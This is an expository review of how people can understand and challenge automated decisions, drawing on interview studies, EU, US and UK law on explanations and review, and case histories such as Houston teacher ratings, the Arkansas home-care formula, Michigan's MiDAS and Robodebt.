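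Encouragingly, hopeless appeals seem to have disappeared while justified ones survived. However, so few appeals succeeded that the true effect on successful appeals could be anything from a loss of about half to a modest gain. The form also gave moderators useful information, which may have helped some appeals succeed that would otherwise have failed, hiding the loss of others. A successful appeal also does not mean that the ban was a mistake, because moderators looked for regret and an understanding of the rules, and could forgive someone they had rightly banned.

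Atreja and colleagues varied the effort of appealing, not the explanation, but their pilot also provided some evidence about explanations. The ban message normally gave the reason for the ban, but 11 of the 34 people who completed the appeal form in the pilot wrote that they did not know why the moderators had banned them. The researchers then changed the form so that the first question asked people to copy the reason from the message.

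## What decision subjects, advisers and experts say they need

Interviews and public consultations let people ask for things beyond the letters and appeal routes that researchers choose to show them in experiments. Across several such studies, potential decision subjects, advisers who help people challenge decisions, and specialists in law and regulation made five kinds of request. An explanation of one outcome would meet only a small part of them.

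| Need | Typical requests | Does an explanation of one outcome meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the case | The reason for the decision, the rule behind it, the evidence | In part: it can report what drove the output, but rarely the rule or the evidence |
| Information about the system | Its purpose, its data, how developers built it | Hardly: it names a few inputs |
| A person to speak to | Someone who listens and can change the outcome | No |
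| Help with the argument | An adviser, a mediator, others in the same position | No, though an adviser may find a ground in it |
| A say in whether and how the system is used | Consultation, trial periods, collective challenges | No, though many explanations together may reveal a pattern |

### A reason, not a list of weights

For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes for short stays, mostly in the Netherlands and Spain. Each received a fictional letter from their own city with a warning for illegal holiday letting and a possible penalty of €21,750. They had six weeks to object by telephone. The letter mentioned an AI system, which the researchers then described on an information sheet. They based the system on one that Amsterdam had designed to help staff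 prioritise reports of illegal lets but had not put into use by January 2024.

The sheet included a simulated SHAP explanation, a list of seven features that had raised the risk score. The street had a weight of 3.87, and whether the report was anonymous had a weight of 2.5. Together these made up about two-thirds of the total weight, although neither shows whether a particular owner broke the rules. The other five features were about the property and how long the owner had lived there.

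All the participants first wanted to know why the city had flagged them, and they could not learn this from the list. "Tell me the things I have actually missed," one said. The complaint would be fair even if the list were perfectly faithful, because the list only showed what had raised a score, while the city was accusing the owner of breaking a rule. An owner with a licence needs to know the accusation and can answer it by sending the licence. An owner who never let the home has to prove that no letting took place, and would need to see the city's evidence, such as an advertisement or the dates of the supposed stays.

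Legal experts had similar trouble with explanations generated by real software. For *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025), researchers contacted about thirty experts in data protection law and AI, received nine completed questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews. The experts played the part of a bank's legal adviser and assessed explanations of loan refusals by a model with 81.5% accuracy. Each expert saw a SHAP chart of the model as a whole and two of three explanations of the individual refusal: a SHAP chart, a set of counterfactuals, and a rule paired with a counterfactual rule.

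Most of the experts found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete. They were harshest about the chart of the whole model, which contained nothing about the customer. They were less critical of the counterfactuals. A small majority of the six people who assessed these thought a customer could use them to contest the refusal, though that majority may depend on one or two people. One expert pointed out that counterfactuals let customers check whether the bank had entered their data correctly. However, the experts generally considered them inadequate for judging whether a refusal was lawful and fair.

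Each expert assessed the refusals of two applicants, one whom the model had correctly rated as high-risk and one whom it had wrongly rated that way. Their answers hardly differed between the two cases. One expert said that the necessary information was the same because it concerned how the model worked. This fits the formal analysis, since an explanation of the model's output can look the same whether the output is right or wrong. But State and colleagues asked whether the explanations were clear and adequate, not whether the refusals were right, so the study doesn't show whether a lawyer would have noticed the mistake.

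### How much people want to know about the system

Yurrita and colleagues recruited seven people with low knowledge of AI, seven with medium and seven with high, because they expected knowledge to affect what people would ask for. Those with low knowledge were mostly uninterested in how the system worked, because they could not see how to use that information to challenge a decision. Those with medium knowledge wanted to know more about the data, which might let them raise questions about bias or privacy, but they too were unsure how to use technical details.

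The exceptions were participants with experience in AI fairness, who wanted to examine how developers had built the model and recognised that many of its features were choices someone could dispute. Only two of the 21 participants worked on AI from a fairness perspective, so this finding rests on very few people.

People may need information about the system even if they don't ask for it. Some participants raised concerns about the system only after studying the information sheet, and a few said they would not have read the sheet outside the interview. Someone who receives only a letter may never think of an objection to the system, and so never ask for the information that would support one. All the participants had at least a bachelor's degree and were used to dealing with organisations online. People without those advantages might find the sheet even less useful.

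Schmude and colleagues interviewed 14 regulation specialists, who distinguished descriptive explanations from normative ones. A descriptive explanation covers how the system produces its output, while a normative one covers the rules and reasons behind the decision and the use of the system, including who is responsible. One specialist said that legal scholars expect normative explanations, but technical methods mostly supply descriptive ones. Another said that a descriptive explanation could not show that a decision was "correct, accurate, and legit". The home owners made a similar complaint when they asked for a reason and got a list of weights.

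Social counsellors, who advise people on dealing with welfare agencies, seem to get more out of explanations. In *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop* (2026), Schmude, Pahr and colleagues worked with them to design and test an interface for understanding and contesting the results of a welfare fraud detection system. The counsellors gave priority to information about procedure and to tools for exploring the model's predictions, a request close to the what-if query. They wanted short, plain explanations, written with regard for how the contents might affect a client emotionally. The explanations helped them discuss a decision with the client and find reasons to contest it. Counsellors probably find this easier than most decision subjects do because they see many cases and learn to recognise a weak decision.

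### Someone to speak to

The home owners generally wanted a person to review their case. They doubted that software would change its own output and thought people could handle unclear situations better. Many also wanted the reviewer to understand AI. One wanted the city to hear the owner's side before it issued a warning. The counsellors also considered human intervention crucial. Several of the Australian submissions that Lyons and colleagues analysed insisted on human review, one arguing that everyone has a right to a final decision by a person.

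But a human decision-maker may be no easier to challenge. Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, studied two public services that did not use algorithms. They spoke to Irula families near Chennai, in southern India, who were applying for free land deeds. The Irula are a historically marginalised Indigenous community. They also spoke to people around Boston who were seeking or trying to keep subsidised housing. The 44 participants included 26 applicants, advisers who helped applicants, and officials.

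In the Indian villages, participants described officials who asked for bribes, forgot applications or claimed never to have received them. Residents of one village said a local leader had pushed them down the housing list because they had not supported him in an election. In response, coordinators from a local charity kept copies of every application and asked officials to sign and date them at each meeting. Some families' applications had disappeared without a decision, so a better explanation would have been little use to them.

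The Boston applicants had formal rights of appeal, but they could lose their chance if they didn't answer a letter from the housing authority, generally within ten days. One woman who had checked on her application regularly for about a decade discovered that her name was no longer on the waiting list, and staff told her to reapply.

### Who has to understand the decision

Another woman in the Boston study appealed when the housing authority denied her priority status, and she won. When the researchers asked whether she knew the reason for the denial, she said, "I still don't understand actually why we were denied." Her case manager had understood it and guided her through the appeal.

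Her appeal suggests that somebody has to understand the decision, but that it need not be the decision subject. This complicates a view that many of the experts share. "Contesting presupposes understanding," one of the regulation specialists said. Many of the Australian submissions also treated explanation as a necessary step, because people need some information about a decision before they can judge whether to challenge it. Karusala and colleagues agree that information is necessary, but find that it is not sufficient. An explanation too technical for most applicants could still help those whose adviser understands it. It would not help applicants without an adviser, and participants in Boston said that advisers often struggled to reach people when they needed help.

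Advisers also know which facts matter, and an explanation of the decision may not include them. A lawyer in the Boston study described tenants who go to a hearing about losing their housing assistance and say only that they are sorry and it won't happen again. The lawyer would instead tell the authority that the client is in treatment for anxiety and depression, and that the client's doctor will review the medication. These facts can support a claim for reasonable accommodation, the legal duty to adjust rules for disabled people. A faithful explanation of why the authority wanted to end the assistance would probably list the incidents, and a tenant who read it might still prepare only an apology and not mention the treatment.

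Some people also need persuading to appeal. The woman who won had emigrated from El Salvador and had not wanted to "stir up trouble". Even after winning, she said she would not appeal again, because she was grateful to be in the country and did not want to bother anybody. Another case manager said she explained the options in everyday language and often relied on a friend or relative whom the client trusted.

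Karusala and colleagues found many of their Boston applicants through lawyers and case managers, and reached the Indian villages through a charity. People who challenged a decision without help are therefore probably under-represented, so the study is good evidence of what advisers contribute but weaker evidence of how many people need one. But the home owners, whom the researchers recruited through housing websites, posters and personal contacts, also asked for help. Many wanted an independent third party in the process, and one described this person as "equally informed but who did not build the system".

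### Disputing the system instead of the result

Most of the homeowners wanted to sort out their own case first. Some began to question the system itself when they imagined they had never let the home and had to prove it. Even then, they thought a challenge to the system would work better if many people brought it together. One said they would consider joining a group if others had received the letter, but would not try to discredit the city's AI alone.

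Explanations of single outcomes could be useful to such a group, even if each is useless to the person who receives it. Knowing that her street raised her score does not help an owner much. But if forty owners compared their lists and found that the same few streets always came first, they would have some evidence that the city was concentrating on certain neighbourhoods. Somebody would have to collect the lists, though, and the owners would have to be willing to share them.

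The regulation specialists considered a real system that France's family benefits agency uses to predict welfare fraud. It covers 13 million households and flags about 100,000 a year for detailed investigation. The model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts and converts the total into a probability, so its formula is fairly easy to write down. When the researchers asked for advice for a fictional claimant whom the system had flagged, one specialist replied that "she doesn't stand a chance", believing that the designers had deliberately chosen indicators that counted against people like her.

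Other specialists observed that if an agency has followed all its rules, there may be nothing to contest in an individual decision, but information about the pattern of decisions could show that the policy behind them is bad. A faithful explanation might then only confirm that the agency had treated the claimant as it intended. Several of the specialists thought individual explanations and challenges would achieve little until someone dealt with the policy.

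Some of the Australian submissions proposed that people should be able to contest a system's design, its training data and its effects on whole groups, and that class actions should be available. The information commissioner of the state of Victoria suggested that people should also be able to contest an algorithm that might affect them in future. Other submitters doubted that individuals could contest complex systems. A group at the accounting firm KPMG argued that the burden should not fall only on victims. Most of the submissions came from academics and companies, and Lyons and colleagues warn that the communities most exposed to automated decisions may have different views.

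In one dispute in the Indian villages, people understood why they had been refused but objected to the rule itself. A woman whose husband had disappeared could not get a card entitling her to widows' benefits because she had no death certificate. She and others in a similar position applied repeatedly, and the district's top official refused each time. They eventually went to his office as a group, the media took an interest, and he issued the cards. Near Boston, legal organisations used public consultations to get housing authorities to consider fewer years of applicants' criminal records, a change that could help people who would never have appealed.

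Both the people who would have to contest decisions and the people who advise agencies worry about the amount of work. One regulation specialist predicted that an agency that made its decisions properly contestable would be "submerged by requests and contestation". The home owners agreed that correcting an AI system's mistakes was not their job, and a few wanted compensation for the time it would take. One owner suggested that the city contact owners to discuss its reasons before sending any warning. If the owner had a licence, that conversation could settle the matter without anyone explaining the model.

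## What the law entitles a person to know and to challenge

The home owners wanted a reason for the city's warning and a person who could withdraw it. Laws on automated decisions grant some of this, but discussions of them often confuse three rights. A right to reasons obliges the operator to explain its decision to people. A right to human review obliges it to have a person look at the decision again. A right to reversal would oblige it to change a wrong decision. A bank could fulfill the first two duties by giving reasons and holding a review, and still refuse the woman whose debt-to-income ratio it has wrong.

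### Two articles of the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 15 lets people ask an organisation what data it holds about them and get a copy. Under Article 15(1)(h) they can also ask whether it makes automated decisions about them and, if so, get "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences.

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under Article 22(3), a bank that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least provide human intervention and let the person express their point of view and contest the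 decision.

The GDPR does not describe what contesting a decision involves. It sets no qualifications for the reviewer, no level of evidence that would require a review or a reversal, and no duty to explain why a challenge failed. Article 22(3) does not include a right to an explanation. Recital 71 mentions one, but recitals are not binding. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued on this basis that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation of individual decisions. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that Article 15 provided one.

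### When a score counts as the decision

An operator can try to escape Article 22 by pointing out that a person, or another company, had the last word. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, did this in *OQ v Land Hessen*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided in 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries that she said were wrong. It told her the score and outlined its methods, but cited trade secrecy in refusing to say which factors it used and how it weighted them. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the lending decisions.

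The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. A narrower reading would have left a gap, because the agency could have said it had decided nothing, and the bank generally did not know how the agency had calculated the score. The CJEU also described Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. When a national law authorises automated decisions, its safeguards must include at least human intervention and the rights to express a view and to challenge the decision.

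The ruling puts the duties on the agency, which closes one of the gaps that let each party say that someone else has the answer. A reviewer at the agency can correct a score, but presumably cannot make a bank lend. The ruling also covers only scores that a bank relies on "strongly", so a bank that treats the score as one consideration among several could argue that neither the score nor its own decision falls under Article 22.

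### What the operator has to explain

The dispute over explanations that reached the court began when a phone operator refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as unable to pay. The consumer-law post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) recounts that she took the matter to the Austrian data protection authority. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weighting. The information it sent her showed very good credit standing, which is hard to reconcile with the refusal.

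An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the agency had not explained enough. That decision became final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, rejected her application. She went to court again, and an expert whom the court appointed drew up a list of what she needed:

- the personal data that went into the score
- the mathematical formula
- the value assigned to her for each factor
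- the intervals within which different data received the same value
- a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the rest

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that people are entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this requirement. The explanation must let people understand which of their data the system used, and the system's complexity does not excuse the operator from providing it. For a credit profile, the Austrian court could find it enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed with different data, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

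The words "actually applied" mean that the law requires an explanation to be faithful to the method used. If the agency's real profiling differed from the equal weighting it had described, the agency has to explain the difference. But the court did not give CK the list of other people's scores that she could have used to check the explanation herself.

The CJEU also stated that, for automated decisions, the main purpose of Article 15(1)(h) is to let people "effectively" express their views and contest the outcome. It reasoned that those rights would not fully protect someone who could not first understand the reasons for the decision. The court therefore treated understanding as necessary for a proper challenge, but did not hold that it is enough. The Austrian court had asked whether the information must allow a challenge in a "real, profound and promising way", and the CJEU did not adopt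 that test. An explanation may therefore be lawful even if it gives its reader no promising ground for a challenge. The formal analysis suggests that many counterfactuals will be of this kind.

The ruling is firmer on trade secrets. An operator that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU held that such a blanket rule is incompatible with the GDPR. The applicant may still never see the formula, but the company no longer decides that alone. This procedure helps much less when a system is hard to understand rather than secret.

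### Newer European rules on credit and AI

The GDPR's special rights apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive does not have this limit. Under Article 18(8), a consumer can ask for human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. The consumer can then obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, express a view, and request a review of both the assessment and the lending decision. Lenders must also tell rejected applicants about the right to a human assessment and the procedure for contesting the decision. If the refusal is based on a search of a credit database, they must give the result of the search and name the database. National rules implementing the directive must apply from 20 November 2026. For ordinary consumer loans, Article 18(8) provides the clearest European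 right to a review, though it does not specify when the lender must change its decision.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers more kinds of decision but grants fewer rights. It applies when an operator bases a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including ones that assess creditworthiness, sort job applications or determine access to public benefits. People who believe the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can obtain a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision does not have to be fully automated, so a job applicant may be entitled to an explanation even if a recruiter signed the rejection. The article does not include a right to a review, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same explanation.

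It is not entirely clear whether Article 86 applies yet. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the final approval of the AI part in June, and KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) puts its entry into force in July. According to a July summary in The National Law Review, it postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Those duties are in the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in the ninth, and its original starting date was 2 August 2026, so on a literal reading people can probably use it now. But a bank could reply that the postponed chapter also contains the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so the right can't apply to any system until those rules do.

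The part of the Omnibus that would amend the GDPR is still a proposal, so Articles 15 and 22 stand as the court interpreted them. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October. Talks cannot begin until the European Parliament has its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Rudl expects that position in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026).

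The Commission wanted to rewrite Article 22 as a list of situations in which operators may automate decisions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states were also wary, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early Council text that appeared to drop the restructuring. A June draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), kept one practical point. It would clarify that automation can count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. This would make it easier for banks to use the contract exception, though they would still owe applicants the safeguards that go with it.

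The same draft would let operators charge for or refuse an access request made with abusive intent if they can show reasonable grounds for believing it excessive. This matters because an access request is often the only way to see the data behind an automated refusal. A bank might be tempted to call a persistent applicant abusive, although under the draft repeated requests are not automatically excessive.

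### Reasons and corrections in the United States

For decades, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit, whether or not a computer was involved. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days to notify an applicant of a refusal. The notice must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. A statement that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not specific enough. But the official commentary does not require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, and it suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The Act does not require a human to review the refusal. A court can order a remedy if the lender discriminated unlawfully, but showing that the lender misjudged an applicant's ability to repay does not by itself prove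 discrimination.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people see and dispute the credit data behind a lender's decision. A lender that refuses someone because of a consumer report (the file a credit agency sells) must name the agency and disclose any credit score it used, along with the main factors behind the score. The applicant then has 60 days to ask for a free copy of the report and can dispute anything in it. The agency normally has 30 days to investigate, and must correct or delete anything it finds wrong or cannot verify. This procedure is far more definite than the GDPR's right to contest, but it ends with a corrected report. The applicant can have the correction sent to the lender, but the lender does not have to reconsider the loan.

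Colorado's legislature went further in its 2024 AI Act. When a high-risk system contributes to an adverse decision about a loan, a job or another important matter, the 2024 text requires the operator to state the principal reasons and the sources of the data, let the person correct wrong data, and offer an appeal, with human review if technically feasible. It exempts banks that regulators already examine under comparable rules. Lawmakers postponed the Act's start from February to June 2026 while they considered replacing it, so the version in force may differ from the 2024 text.

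From 1 January 2027, larger businesses must comply with the rules on automated decisions under California's privacy law. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in significant decisions such as hiring and lending. People can ask how the system used their information to reach its output, and can usually opt out of its use beforehand. A business need not offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who understands the output and has the authority to overturn the decision. Few other laws describe the reviewer's powers. However, the privacy law exempts much of the data covered by federal financial privacy law, so the rules may do little for people applying for bank loans.

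### The British version

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 2026. Operators may now make significant decisions automatically on most legal grounds, with tighter limits when they use sensitive data such as health records. But they must give people information about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A decision counts as solely automated if it involves no meaningful human involvement, so the rules should still apply when a clerk approves every output without reading it. British courts may consider the two CJEU rulings but do not have to follow them.

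The table compares the regimes. In the last column, "no stated test" means the law does not specify what evidence would require the operator to change the decision.

| Law | When it applies | Reasons | Human review | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Significant decisions that are solely automated | Yes, on request | Yes | No stated test |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Consumer credit, if automation is involved | Yes, on request | Yes, on request | No stated test |
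| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decisions based on certain high-risk AI | Yes, on request | No | No |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Any refusal of credit | Yes, the principal ones | No | Through a court, for discrimination |
| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | Refusals based on a consumer report | In part: the agency, the score and its main factors | No | Corrects the report, not the decision |
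| Colorado AI Act, 2024 text | Adverse decisions to which high-risk AI contributed | Yes | If technically feasible | No stated test |
| California regulations | Significant decisions with little or no human judgement | Yes, on request | If offered in place of an opt-out | No stated test |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Yes | Yes | No stated test |

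The last column contains little because nobody has a general right to a loan or a job, and legislators are reluctant to tell a bank whom to lend to. Other areas of law can still supply a test, since courts can set aside an unlawful decision by a public agency. But when a private organisation's refusal is mistaken yet lawful, the organisation itself largely decides whether a challenge succeeds.

### Does a right to an explanation amount to much?

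Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), argue that the United States should have an individual right to contest AI decisions, and examine the GDPR as a model. They classify contest schemes by whether the law sets precise rules or a loose standard, and by whether it offers only a procedure or also a substantive right that the person can enforce. The GDPR's right to contest is a loose standard with little detail. The American procedure for disputing credit reports is much more precise, specifying a deadline, who must investigate, and what happens if the agency cannot verify an entry.

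Emre Bayamlıoğlu also finds the right to contest underdeveloped, but sees more potential in it. In *The right to contest automated decisions under the GDPR*, he treats it as a guarantee of due process, so the operator has to disclose whatever a person would need to know to contest a decision. This is a better starting point than asking how much of an algorithm a layperson can understand. For the loan applicant, the recorded figures would take priority over any account of the model.

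Others doubt that such individual rights will do much good. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale warned in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) of a "transparency fallacy", since most people lack the time, money and expertise to use the explanations they would receive. Harsher critics have called the right to explanation a procedural sedative or a regulatory fiction. The fall in appeals in the Dublin experiment gives some support to the comparison with a sedative, though people with no good grounds to appeal may not have been harmed.

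The 2025 ruling is the best evidence for the view that the right has real force. The CJEU called it "a genuine right to an explanation", rejected complexity as an excuse for not giving one, and barred companies from deciding for themselves whether trade secrets justify withholding information. This effectively ends the argument that the GDPR contains no such right. It is a much weaker answer to Kaminski and Urban, because CK's victory concerned what the agency must tell her. The judgment does not specify who must reconsider her rating or what would oblige that person to change it. It also came more than five years after an Austrian court first found in her favour, in a dispute over a contract costing €10 a month.

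### A lawful notice and the wrong debt ratio

Suppose the woman whom the bank refused earns £3,000 a month and pays £1,110 towards her debts, which gives the true ratio of 37%. A credit agency has listed one loan twice, adding £300 a month, so the bank's records show £1,410 and a ratio of 47%. If EU law applied, the bank might send her this:

> We assessed your application automatically, using your age, income, debt-to-income ratio, length of employment, transaction history and the amount you requested. Our system estimated your chance of repaying at 46%, and we require 50%. If you had asked for £2,000 less, we would have approved the loan. You can ask a member of staff to review this decision and send us anything you would like them to consider.

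The notice is short and clear, names the data, explains how a change would have altered the result, and offers a review. A court could well accept it as an explanation under the 2025 ruling. But the notice would not have revealed the error, because it tells the applicant only that the bank used her ratio. She knows the ratio is 37% and would reasonably assume that the bank does too.

Her lawyer could argue that the notice is defective. The court requires an explanation that lets people understand which of their personal data the system used, and here the data is arguably the figure 47%, not the words "debt-to-income ratio". If so, the bank would have to print the figure, and she would spot the mistake at once. But the judgment assigns the checking of data to a different right, the general right of access in the opening words of Article 15(1). The bank can therefore argue that its explanation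 need not let her check the figures, as long as it sends them when she asks.

If she asks, she should receive the 47% within a month, and can demand a correction under Article 16 of the GDPR. She can then contest the refusal with her payslips and loan statements. But she has no reason to ask unless she suspects something or routinely checks such files. The Consumer Credit Directive improves her chances of noticing the error, because the bank must give her the result of its database search, which might show the same loan twice. A member of staff might also happen to mention the number. Even then, none of these provisions expressly requires the bank to rerun its model at 37%, where the estimate would be 0.52 and she would pass.

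An American lender could send a shorter notice that would help her slightly more. One of the standard reasons on Regulation B's sample form is "Excessive obligations in relation to income". This also gives no figure, but it identifies the right fact, and someone with a ratio of 37% might find it odd. The lender would also have to tell her about her free credit report, where she could find the duplicated loan and dispute it. The report would help only if the error was in the agency's records. If a clerk at the bank had instead typed her monthly income as 2,360 rather than 3,000, the ratio would again be 47%, but she would find no mistake in the report.

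## Case histories of challenged systems

In the invented loan case, the reader knows from the start that the bank has the wrong ratio, but in real disputes nobody knows about the error at first, and the operator usually denies it. Courts, regulators and inquiries have examined some of these disputes closely enough to establish what made the operator back down.

### Teachers' scores in Houston

From 2011 the school district in Houston, Texas, rated many teachers partly on a score that the software company SAS calculated from pupils' test results. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the software compared the average progress of a teacher's pupils with the state average. It then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate was. A result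 below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five bands. With a standard error of 2.00, for example, a teacher whose pupils' progress was 4.02 points below the state average would score −2.01 and be placed in the lowest band, but a teacher whose pupils were 3.98 points below would score −1.99 and be placed in the band above. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

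SAS treated its algorithms as trade secrets, so even the district couldn't explain a score, and it admitted that it never checked the scores it received. Teachers got a general description of the method, a guide to reading their report and a list of the pupils linked to them. They could not recalculate a score from these, and neither could their expert witness, who had seen far more of the code than any teacher. Even if someone found a mistake, the district would not promptly correct it, because it would have to pay for a new analysis of every teacher, which might change everyone else's scores.

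Nine teachers and their union sued. The court compared them with two air traffic controllers whom the government had dismissed after drug tests. An appeals court had overturned those dismissals because the urine samples no longer existed and could not be retested, even though the controllers had heard how the laboratory worked and had the chance to question its director. By the same reasoning, the teachers needed a way to test their scores. Freiesleben and colleagues use theorems to make much the same distinction between explanations and evidence.

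The teachers lost every other argument. They said the scores were biased and unstable, and prominent researchers testified on each side (Ravitch, 2017, *Audrey Amrein-Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM*). But the court held that governments may use "blunt tools" if it is rational to think they might work. Federal courts had already rejected similar complaints from teachers in Florida and Tennessee.

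The ruling only allowed the remaining claim to go to trial, and the district settled that autumn, so no court decided whether any teacher's score was wrong. According to the American Federation of Teachers' *Federal Suit Settlement*, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not independently test, and to pay $237,000 in legal costs.

### Home care in Arkansas and Idaho

In January 2016, Arkansas began using a formula to decide how many hours of help with tasks such as dressing and bathing disabled people received at home. Nurses had previously decided this using their own judgement. The formula sorted people into groups by diagnosis and their answers to questions about their needs. Most could get fewer than 40 hours a week, as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). Seven people sued, alleging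 that the change had cut their hours by 43% on average, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*.

Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that the lawsuit also revealed software errors. The vendor had installed a version that ignored problems related to diabetes, and a coding mistake involving cerebral palsy gave hundreds of people the wrong hours, usually too few. Nobody could have found these errors by reading a letter about their own hours.

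The judge, however, banned the formula in May 2018 because the state had not properly told the public that it was changing the method, as the Arkansas Department of Human Services recounts in *Court Ordered Information*. The plaintiffs therefore won without proving that anyone's hours were wrong. The state's Supreme Court had also excused them from going through the department's own appeals first.

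The first court order, in February 2017, protected only the seven plaintiffs, out of about 8,800 people in the programme, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge: End care-hours setup* (2018). When the judge later banned the formula for everyone, federal officials told the state that it could not go back to relying on nurses' discretion either, according to the same newspaper's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. The department tried to bring the formula back through an emergency rule, which the judge also blocked. The ban was permanent by the time the state's Supreme Court ruled on the aftermath, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019).

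A similar dispute in Idaho centered on the formula the state used to set care budgets for about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities. Some budgets fell sharply in 2011, but the state did not explain the cuts and said the formula was a trade secret. A federal court made the state disclose it, and the claimants' experts found that its designers had discarded about two-thirds of the records they had collected because the data were incomplete or implausible. In 2016 the court held that the formula was too unreliable to satisfy due process and that the notices did not give people enough information to challenge their budgets. It also required the state to ensure that claimants had a suitable person to help them. In a 2017 settlement, the state agreed to build a new formula.

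### Automated accusations of fraud in Michigan

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System), which automated accusations against claimants as well as calculations. It compared the earnings claimants reported with those their employers reported. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and MiDAS could spread them evenly over the quarter's thirteen weeks. If a man earned $6,500 in the first half of a quarter and then lost his job, he would appear to have earned $500 every week, including the weeks in which he truthfully claimed benefits.

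The software then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used, asking whether they had intentionally given false information. If they did not reply within ten days, the system made a finding of fraud. The notices did not identify the wages or weeks in dispute. Claimants had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount, so $1,500 in benefits could become a debt of $7,500 before interest. Many first heard of the accusation when the state took money from their wages or tax refunds, after the 30 days to appeal had passed.

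When staff later reviewed about 22,000 findings that the software had made alone, they concluded that 93% were wrong. They only had to look at the files, not understand the software. The lack of a simple explanation did real damage in this case, because a notice that named the weeks and the wages would probably have let many of the claimants it reached answer the accusation at once.

The agency stopped making fully automated findings of fraud in 2015, under pressure from lawsuits, and refunded about $21 million. Compensation took longer, partly because the state argued that people had sued too late. In 2019 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that the time limit ran from the day the state took the money, not from the day it sent the notice. The court allowed claims for damages in 2022, and the state agreed to pay $20 million.

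### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, the source of Vredenburgh's example of the seasonal workers, used the same shortcut on a much larger scale from 2015 to 2019. The welfare department took a person's yearly income from tax records and, if nobody supplied better figures, divided it by 26 to estimate their income for each fortnight. If a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while on benefits for the other half, the department would calculate her income as A$1,000 in every fortnight. It would then conclude that she had hidden A$13,000 of income and demand some of her benefits back.

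Anyone with a calculator could have followed the averaging. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that it did not fit the law, which based entitlement on what people actually earned each fortnight. But it took until November 2019 for a court to declare one of the debts invalid.

The delay had several causes, none of them the complexity of the method. The early letters asked people to confirm their income but did not properly explain the averaging. Those who worked it out then had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old from employers that no longer existed. Most of the debts were also too small to justify hiring a lawyer.

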